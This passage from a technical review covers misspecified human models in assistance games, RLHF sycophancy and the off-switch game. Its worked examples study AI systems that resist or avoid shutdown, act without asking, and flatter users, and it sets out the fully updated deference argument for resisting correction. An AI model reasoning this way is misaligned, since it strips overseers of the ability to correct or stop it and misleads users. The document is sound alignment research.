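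Better human models therefore reliably help when designers can reduce H's values to a few unknown numbers that her behaviour would identify. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for open-ended values, and Freedman and colleagues' results with wrong lists of options showed how harmful the rare bad cases can be.

### Is she teaching or just acting?

Designers who can't find the right human model can still ask which wrong model would do less damage. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) study this question for a choice that is especially important in CIRL, whether R should interpret H as literal or pedagogic. A *literal* H pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* H chooses actions that will teach R about it.

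In their example, H is allowed to walk on the pavement, and R must infer whether she is also allowed on the grass. If she is, a literal H takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic H always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose R starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed and then sees her use the pavement. The probability falls to 1/3 if R assumes she is literal and to 0 if it assumes she is pedagogic. R therefore infers too little from her choice if it wrongly assumes she is literal, and too much if it wrongly assumes she is pedagogic.

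Milli and Dragan prove that the pedagogic learner's mistake is at least as costly in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Write U(human, learner) for that payoff. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

A pedagogic H does at least as well with a pedagogic learner as with a literal one, because the pedagogic learner is its best partner. With a literal learner, a pedagogic H does at least as well as a literal H, by the definition of teaching. A literal H does at least as well with a literal learner as with a pedagogic one, because the literal learner is its best partner. The last two comparisons imply that a literal learner with a pedagogic H never does worse than a pedagogic learner with a literal H.

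They tested this on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. The participants moved through coloured grids towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, so R had eight possible reward functions to choose from. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points a learner would later score after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach.

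As the theorem predicts, treating literal people as teachers was worse than treating teachers as literal. The literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic learner even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations, where H followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic learner did better with teachers.

Part of the explanation is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model better described only 70% of the participants who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner should still have come out ahead. They conclude that people must also depart from the teaching model in unidentified ways, and that the literal learner is more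 robust to those departures.

Giving the pedagogic learner a model that mixed teaching with literal behaviour didn't help, although this model predicted people's actions much better. Milli and Dragan show that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences. A version of their counterexample has nine customers in a café. Three prefer coffee, of whom two order coffee and one orders hot chocolate. Six prefer tea, of whom four order tea and two order hot chocolate. Two human models agree about the coffee-lovers but differ about how often a tea-lover orders hot chocolate:

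| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a tea-lover orders hot chocolate | 1/3 (correct) | 2/3 |
| Relative probability of all nine orders | 4 | 1 |
| Chance that someone who orders hot chocolate is a tea-lover, from an even prior | 1/2 | 2/3 (correct) |
| Probability given to all nine true preferences | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model A predicts the orders better, but Model B is better at inferring who likes what. This is because the prior wrongly treats both preferences as equally common, when there are twice as many tea-lovers, and Model B's error happens to compensate. With the right prior, Model A does better, giving the true preferences a probability of 0.148 compared with Model B's 0.128. Correcting one part of a learner may therefore expose an error elsewhere. Hong and colleagues' formula allows this, because it sets only an upper limit on the error. That limit falls as the model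 improves, but the actual error can rise while staying under it.

### The human model behind language models

Most of the learners so far acted in grids and games, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies a similar approach to language models. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

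To turn choices into scores, the standard method assumes the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

The right-hand side is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. RLHF therefore relies on a fixed human model.

Fixing β at 1 does little harm if all choices are equally reliable, because a different β would only rescale the scores. When reliability varies, it can distort the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose a correct medical answer is 5 units better than an incorrect one, but raters struggle to tell them apart and choose with β = 0.2. Suppose also that a good poem is 1 unit better than a bad one, and raters judge poems with β = 2. The fitted gap is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the medical answers and 2 × 1 = 2 for the poems, so training puts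 more weight on the less important difference.

### How training amplifies flattery

Systematic errors can do more damage than uneven reliability. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, and it often increases after RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this increase from the raters' choices to the finished model.

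They start with the last stage, where developers raise the scores of the model's answers without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised version, the trained model produces answer y with a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(s × r(y))

where s is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees in 20% of its answers. If every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40% at s = 1 and 65% at s = 2. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the share would be 2.7% at s = 1. A small bias in the scores therefore has most effect when the original model is unsure whether to agree.

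Agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(s × r) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. With weak optimisation, this reduces to comparing the average scores of the two groups. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many good corrections.

The scores come from the raters, so Shapira and colleagues next ask which patterns of choice lead to higher average scores for agreement. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer agreement, and then average over pairs. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model favours agreement exactly when this average is positive. The reward model can therefore favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer agreement 70% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only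 once in 10,000 times in the tenth, the average is −0.16.

Shapira and colleagues show with a counterexample that even the sign of the average can mislead when raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose raters compare every pair among three agreeing answers and one correction equally often. They split evenly between any two agreeing answers. One agreeing answer beats the correction 99% of the time, but the other two each beat it only 20% of the time.

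No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because answers that tie with each other should do equally well against the correction, and these don't. The average log-odds of +0.61 suggest a bias towards agreement. But the best-fitting scores for the three agreeing answers are about 0.40, −0.43 and −0.43 relative to the correction, so agreement scores 0.15 lower on average. Whether training favours agreement or correction therefore depends on how a wrong human model averages choices it can't fit.

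Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can't happen if the bias is large compared with the model's errors. Let e be the average error in the predicted probabilities, and let all the real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Agreement scores higher on average whenever the bias, measured in average log-odds, exceeds e / (δ(1 − δ)). With an average error of 2 percentage points and δ = 0.1, a bias above about 0.22 is enough. In the example with four answers, the average error is 26 percentage points and δ is 0.01, so the theorem doesn't rule out a reversal.

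They also measured the bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others. This supports their account of the mechanism, although they measured the bias using answers from a model instructed to agree or disagree, and ordinary answers may differ.

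They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is 1 in the example where agreement scores 1 and correction 0. The remedy requires software that reliably detects such agreement, and they haven't tested it in a full training run.

Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to raters' preferences rather than to a failure of reward modelling. A reward model can predict the raters' choices perfectly and still be a poor guide to what helps the user. The researchers suggest that raters may favour answers that sound supportive or that match their own misconceptions. If matching misconceptions matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but this remains a conjecture.

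### Adjusting β for each judgement

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives each judgement its own β. A separate language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and the method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgement with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, which makes it count for almost nothing.

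One of the paper's examples is the Linda problem, in which most people say that a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake gets a low β on the question and one who avoids it gets a high β, so lowering β for the whole question would discard the good judgement along with the bad one.

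How well the method works depends on how accurate its detector is. Suppose four raters compare the same two answers, and three of them pick the biased one. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1 units higher. If the detector gives D = 0.9 to those three judgements and D = 0.1 to the other, the correct answer scores about 3.6 units higher. If the detector can't tell them apart and gives D = 0.5 to all four, β is 0.5 for each and the biased answer's lead grows to 2.2 units.

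The paper tests the method on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions about 8 biases and the other with 30,000 cases covering 30 biases. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, without using new raters, and varied this proportion in further tests. They report that models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without it, even when much of the data was biased. Performance on unrelated tasks did not decline.

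These results show that the formula can recover correct answers from mostly wrong labels, given outside information about which labels to distrust. The detector provided only part of that information. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types that the detector systematically got backwards, and reversed its outputs for those types. They chose t and k by how well the resulting model distinguished correct answers from biased ones. Questions about probability have correct answers to check against, but for questions about what people value, somebody would have to decide which judgements count as biased, and the raters' choices can't determine that.

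### A reward model without doubts

RLHF resembles CIRL in that a machine learns a reward from human choices through a Boltzmann model. In CIRL, however, R keeps updating its beliefs about θ while it acts. In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model first and then optimise the language model against its scores as though they were correct. This training rewards the language model for asking what the user wants only if asking scores well, and a user's later objections don't change the scores.

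For example, suppose raters compare an agreeing answer with a correction 20 times and prefer the agreeing one 11 times. The fitted reward model scores the agreeing answer ln(11/9) ≈ 0.2 units higher, and strong enough optimisation makes the language model agree almost every time. A learner that started with no preference between the answers and kept its uncertainty would assign only about a 67% probability to the agreeing answer being better, and might gather more evidence before choosing.

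Uncertainty about the reward helps less when data are plentiful. After 20,000 comparisons with the same 55% preference for agreement, a Bayesian learner using the Bradley-Terry model would be practically certain that agreement was better, because a posterior concentrates as readily under a wrong model as under a correct one. If the raters were responding to flattery, this learner would flatter the user too.

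## Whether a learner with a wrong model still accepts correction

Errors in the human model would matter less if people could stop R whenever it went wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine that is unsure what H wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision is evidence about what she wants. A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, instead has an incentive to disable the switch, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

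The argument requires R to be uncertain about H's wishes and to trust her judgement. A wrong human model can undermine both.

### The off-switch game

R is considering an action that is worth U to H. She knows U, but R has only a belief about it. R moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, which gives H a reward of U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. R's incentive to wait is

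Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

π(U) is the probability that H allows an action worth U. The left-hand term is the expected value of letting her decide, and the right-hand term is the expected value of the better option between acting and switching off. R defers to her if Δ is positive.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A rational H would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when H is rational, and that it is positive whenever R thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because R learns from H's decision whether U is positive, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

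This only works if R treats her decision as evidence about U. If R treated the switch as a random event, like a power cut, waiting would be worth 2 times the chance that the power stayed on. That is never more than 2, so R would have no reason to wait.

### How reliable H has to be

Now suppose H makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

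Deferring to H has a higher expected value than acting, which is worth 2, only if H's probability of error, e, is below 0.4. R's own probability of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, R defers only to someone it considers less likely to be wrong than itself. If R were 95% sure that the action was good, it would defer only if it expected H to be wrong less than 5% of the time.

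Sometimes R should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But R can also underestimate a competent adult. If it believes that e is 0.45 when it is really 0.05, it calculates that waiting is worth 1.5 and acts instead, for an expected 2. Waiting would have been worth 5.5, so H loses 3.5. The opposite mistake loses only 0.5 here, because an R that believes e is 0.05 when it is really 0.45 waits and gets 1.5 instead of 2. The first mistake is also harder to discover, because an R that acts without asking never sees what H would have decided.

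Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational H, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. In the example, her error rate would be 1 / (1 + exp(10β)), which is below 0.4 for any β above about 0.04. Even a very erratic H would therefore keep control of important decisions. When R's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(H overrules R's best guess)

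where π′ measures how quickly the chance that she allows an action rises with its value. R's incentive to wait therefore grows with its uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track her interests.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief and any error rates. Their formula shows that H's overall error rate can be a poor guide to whether R should defer to her. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Acting without waiting for H is worth −9.1, so R would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. A nervous H blocks 80% of good actions and every bad one, so waiting for her is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A relaxed H allows every good action and one bad action in ten, so waiting for her is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. R should therefore defer only to the nervous H, even though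 she is wrong 72% of the time and the relaxed H is wrong only 1% of the time.

Wängberg and colleagues treat an H who errs as a rational person who, with some probability, wants the exact opposite. This is the sign flip from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises the setup as artificial because R doesn't learn H's preferences.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that R may also bypass an H who never makes mistakes if the two have different information. Suppose R wants to free up disk space by deleting a folder. Only R knows whether a backup exists, and only H knows whether she needs the folder. Each has an independent 50% chance of being true. Deleting the folder is worth 1, or −5 if H needs it and there is no backup, and keeping it is worth 0. If R always asks but can't mention backups, H refuses whenever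 she needs the folder, and the average result is 0.5. If R deletes the folder without asking when there is a backup and asks when there isn't, the average rises to 0.75.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game where R receives a noisy estimate of what H wants, and found that R was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Designers might try to guarantee deference by making R less certain than the evidence warrants, but this made R less able to choose an action worth proposing, even as it became more willing to wait. The loss was greater when R had more actions to choose from.

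### Obeying orders with the wrong model

Switching R off is one of many orders H might give. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. A blindly obedient robot always follows the order, but the paper's learner estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action for that estimate.

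With a correct model, a learner that acts on the average of its posterior does at least as well in expectation as a robot that always obeys, and does better unless the human, H, is perfectly rational. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If its model is wrong, it may reject good orders just as confidently.

The effect of a wrong β depends on how R forms its estimate. Suppose R starts with a 70% probability that H prefers tea and a 30% probability that she prefers coffee, by one unit in either case. H then orders coffee. With β = 2, the order raises the probability that coffee is her preference from 30% to 76%, so R makes coffee. With β = 0.5, the probability rises only to 41%, and R makes tea.

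A learner that ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes H's orders most probable would make coffee in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β never changes what this maximum-likelihood learner does, because the error only rescales the estimated rewards. This learner also follows H's first order whenever any other learner of this type would. But the proof assumes that H is Boltzmann-rational, so it doesn't cover habits or other systematic errors.

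R can also be wrong about what H might care about. Suppose R assumes that H's reward is her car's speed multiplied by some number θ. The best speed is then the maximum if θ is positive and zero if θ is negative. If she orders R to drive at 50 km/h, R will never obey, because no value of θ makes a moderate speed better than both extremes.

In simulations with ten relevant features, learners missing some of them obeyed less than they should have, and H was sometimes better off with a blindly obedient robot. Learners with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a learner with the right model, and still eventually achieved the best possible results. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving R too many features rather than too few.

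One proposed test for missing features has the robot R obey a fixed number of orders and check whether a maximum-likelihood learner would have followed each one if it had been the first order. The learner should almost always follow a first order, so if it often would not have, R's model is probably missing something and R keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

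The test can miss some errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad action for the same one. It watches H repeatedly choose the good action, predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey a shutdown command.

### When R is uncertain about the wrong thing

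Carey also shows that R can be uncertain about θ and still have no reason to obey a shutdown command. R chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only H knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and R believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

A faulty R can learn about θ from H's orders, but nothing H does will change its decision. R is certain of its faulty formula, which values the risky action at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and both are better than 1. With a probability of 5%, the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and H loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to her expected reward, and the other outcomes can't make up for it because she never earns more than 2.

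Carey then adds a shutdown command and several ways to make R obey it:

| Version of the game | What a faulty R does when θ = 1 | H's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| R decides whether to obey the command | Ignores it | Negative, whatever H does |
| Designers hard-code R to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 if H plays well |
| As above, but R can avoid the states where the command works | Avoids them | Negative |
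| Designers also give R a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working R | 0 |
| R's reward for shutting down equals what it would otherwise expect | Avoids the command if this brings even a tiny gain | Positive if avoiding the command costs R something, negative if it pays |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to these games, because it assumes that R's beliefs about H's reward are correct. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount factor could cause similar problems. The numbers are invented, so the examples show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be.

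Carey concedes that the theorem would hold for an R that was uncertain about everything that could matter, but argues that no computer could reason about every possible world and set of values. Real systems will use approximations, and people need an off switch most when an approximation is wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. R must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and the table shows how hard that is to arrange.

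### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, R can learn about U only by waiting for H's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if R had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions on which deference depends, along with R's uncertainty and H's rationality.

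Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, consider this a fundamental problem. The essay *updated deference* sets out the argument, which a small example can illustrate:

1. R has two remaining theories about what H wants, each with a probability of 50%. Serving the right one would be worth 10 and serving the wrong one 0. H reaches for the off switch.
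2. If R picks a theory at random, it expects 5. If it lets her switch it off, she will pursue her goals herself. She is less capable than R but knows what she wants, so R expects her to achieve 6. R therefore prefers shutdown to guessing.
3. R has a better option. It can prevent the shutdown, study her until it knows which theory is right, and then act on it. If the study costs 1, R expects 9.
4. R can foresee all this, so it resists shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

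If one of the theories is right, H benefits from R's resistance, because she gets 9 instead of the 6 she would get by switching R off. If both are wrong, R still settles on whichever fits her behaviour better and acts on it. If the result is worth −10 to her, she is 16 units worse off than if she had been able to switch R off.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, so people tell it it should let them shut it down. It asks them their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

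If designers stopped R from expecting to learn more from H's behaviour, they would also remove its reason to defer to her. R was willing to defer in the second step only because it believed that her behaviour reflected what she wants, and in that case it can learn from her behaviour. If some uncertainty could never be resolved, R would eventually act on the average of its remaining theories, as though that average were a fixed goal. According to *updated deference*, to keep deferring, R would need to believe that its own conclusions about values would still be wrong after it had considered all the evidence. The essay doesn't offer a formal design for such a machine.

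### Can R be wrong beyond correction?

Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange about this argument between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replied that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every goal except coloured paperclips a probability of zero. He argued that an AI with a sound prior would start with a wide range of possibilities and narrow them down. In the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even observing might be harmful, for example if the machine was blocking a railway line, so it would let people decide unless it was sure they would allow it to keep observing.

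He added that a prior might exclude people's true values but include a very close substitute. If a machine acting on the substitute gave people at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops accepting correction. It stops when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, and because it can predict that point, it will protect itself beforehand. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would learn values so far from human ones that acting on them would destroy everything people care about. He agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, and that a perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want. But that machine wouldn't let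 anyone shut it down either, so if its designers had left out a line of code, they couldn't add it later.

Rohin Shah accepts that an ideal assistant might resist shutdown but doesn't consider this a flaw. He argues that parents who care about their toddler wouldn't kill themselves just because the toddler wished them dead in a rage. He also expects a well-designed assistant to learn very thoroughly before acting, since a thousand years of study would take only a millionth of its time if it had a billion years ahead of it.

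However, Shah's defence applies to an assistant with the right set of possible rewards and the right model of how human behaviour relates to them, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how to specify either. He thinks the margin for error might be very small, but he doubts that a slight error would lead an assistant to conclude that people don't mind being murdered, because so much evidence shows that they do.

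Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell's arguments work unless an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky's do.

Russell's point about the prior does not rule this out, because a wrong human model can mislead R even if R's prior includes the truth. In the earlier example, H prefers tea but sleepily takes the coffee from the front of the shelf. After ten such mornings, an R that started undecided and assumes β = 2 gives odds of 485 million to one that she prefers coffee.

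R now considers throwing out the tea, which is worth 1 if she prefers coffee and −1 if she prefers tea. R estimates that acting is worth almost exactly 1 and that waiting for her decision is worth only 0.88, because it expects her to make the wrong choice 12% of the time. R therefore throws out the tea without asking. If she objects anyway, R's odds that she prefers coffee fall to about 66 million to one, and it concludes that her objection was probably a slip.

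R could do better by also considering that H may act out of habit. But given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, R would need a prior that is roughly right about H's mistakes as well as her values.

Russell's 99.9% figure refers to how much people would benefit, not to how accurate the human model is. Skalse and Abate showed that a small modelling error can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, while Hong and colleagues found conditions under which the reward error stays in proportion to the modelling error. So a nearly correct human model may or may not lead to the near miss that Russell describes. These results also don't establish Yudkowsky's prediction that every known rule would lead to disaster, because the negative theorems describe worst cases.

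### Formal conditions for shutdown

Later work has tried to state exactly what a machine must do for people to stay in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might persuade a user not to end the conversation, or open a new window after being told to stop. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

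- **Obedience:** It shuts down whenever H tells it to, along with any other systems it has created.
- **Vigilance:** It ensures that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse for her on average.
- **Caution:** Shutting it down wouldn't leave her worse off than some neutral baseline, so it can't stay on by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that any system that meets all three conditions leaves H at least as well off, on average, as the baseline. They also prove that obedience and vigilance are exactly what is needed to keep the system from obstructing her if her values change but she remains vigilant.

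CIRL aims for a weaker property called *shutdown alignment*, in which R shuts down whenever it should, whether or not H asks. A chatbot could satisfy this property by manipulating its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then doing the opposite of what they ask. It would shut down at all the right times, but the users would have no control over it, because it would still do the reverse of what they asked even if they wanted it to obey.

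Carey and Everitt prove that CIRL is shutdown aligned if R can control its own shutdown, R sees everything H sees, H never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and R can work out H's values from its observations. A wrong model of H can make the last condition fail.

They propose an algorithm that requires R to satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution while it pursues any other goal. But checking vigilance and caution requires H's true reward function. They concede that designers who had this function could tell R to maximise it, and that a machine should accept correction even when its reward function is wrong. They suggest approximations that don't require full knowledge of H's values, such as training R to explain the consequences of its plans or to prefer reversible actions.

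The difficulty also arises outside CIRL. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents with consistent preferences that care about a shutdown button only because of what follows from pressing it. Such an agent will prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and cause a shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. The paper questions whether the theorem supports predictions of catastrophe.

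Designers could avoid depending on R's judgement by giving R a separate reason to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of the assistance game but requires H's preferences about shutdown to be independent of her other preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives R five separate goals, in order of priority: waiting for H's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It weights these goals so that R never gives up a higher one for a lower one.

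Suppose that task rewards range from −10 to 10 and the weights are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01. R scores +1 on the first goal if it waits and −1 if it acts without asking, so acting lowers its weighted score by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. It could gain at most 1.3 from the goals that acting might serve better. An R that wrongly believes H errs 45% of the time would still expect acting to raise its task reward by 0.5, but that is only 0.005 after weighting, so it waits.

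This kind of deference doesn't depend on R's model of the human. Nayebi's guarantee covers humans with any error rate. If R has learned the five goals imperfectly, the probability that it lies, fails to wait or does something irreversible is at most proportional to its errors in learning and planning. The guarantee doesn't extend to systems that an attacker has modified. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every modified system, whether it will ever stop accepting correction, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

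An R that always waits will also wait for people who shouldn't be making the decision, such as the toddler in the driverless car. If H chose wrongly 90% of the time in the original example, waiting would be worth 6 − 9 = −3, compared with 2 for acting. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and benefiting H are logically independent. To show that his system does both, he has to assume that H is vigilant.

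## Learning the human model instead of writing it down

Many of the failures described so far began with an incorrect hand-written model of the human. An alternative is to learn the model from data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning it from behaviour alone. Every method below therefore replaces the hand-written model with some other assumption about the human.

### Learning the planner from examples

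Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, represent H's planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each move. If the researchers know the rewards, they adjust the network until its moves match H's. Once they have a trained network, they can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until the predicted moves match H's.

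They assume that H plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough to rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's sign flip, so they add one of two further assumptions.

The first assumption is that the researchers know what H wants in some tasks. They train the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then use it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second assumption is that H is close to optimal. In this case the researchers know none of H's rewards, so they first train the network to imitate a perfect planner in 7,000 simulated tasks. They then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit H's behaviour in 8,000 tasks. Starting near optimality steers the network away from the reversed explanation.

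Shah and colleagues tested both routes on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One person planned perfectly. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two people who were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule, making twelve in all. The score is the true reward earned by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

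| The learner's planner | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning formula, no network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

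Learning the planner did better on average than fixing it in advance, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this gain is small compared with the loss from approximating planning with a network. When H planned perfectly, the exact formula scored 98% and the planner learned from known rewards scored 87%.

Their conclusion fits the people without noise better than the others. The exact formula scored only 9% with the Boltzmann-rational person, while both learned planners scored 91%. A written planner is therefore better than a learned one if it is roughly right, but much worse if it isn't. Both learned planners also had thousands of complete policies to learn from, which nobody has for a real person. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned on some tasks may not apply to others.

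### Noticing that no reward fits

A learner can also keep a simple human model and check whether it explains what H does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by having the robot infer β together with θ. The inferred β is high if some reward function makes H's behaviour look nearly optimal. If none does, β is low, and the robot learns little from what she did.

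Suppose R assumes that H prefers either coffee or tea by one unit. If she picks coffee 88% of the time, the best-fitting β is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If she instead chooses whichever cup is cleaner and ends up with coffee half the time, the best-fitting β is 0. R then can't tell what she cares about, but it doesn't treat her choices as evidence that she prefers either drink.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features of the path, including its distance from the table and from the laptop. When people tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, the robot estimated a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every reward function it considered.

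The check failed when the participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop mattered. The check would fail more completely with the H who sleepily takes the front jar. She takes the coffee every time, so a preference for coffee explains her behaviour perfectly and the estimate of β is as high as possible.

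A second study had people push the arm to correct it while it moved. The robot changed its weights θ after each push by the rule

new θ = old θ − α × P(relevant) × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Here θ gives the penalty for each feature, α is the size of the step, and P(relevant) is the probability that the push concerned a feature the robot knows about. To estimate this probability from β, Bobu and colleagues used pushes from 12 other people whom they had told what to correct. So this method, too, relies on some cases where the goal is known.

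In the main test, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new rule led to significantly lower regret than a rule with a fixed β, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes to the rest of the movement. When the robot had the feature, the two rules did not differ significantly. A robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still does the task badly, and participants didn't rate the robot with the new rule as significantly better at understanding what they wanted.

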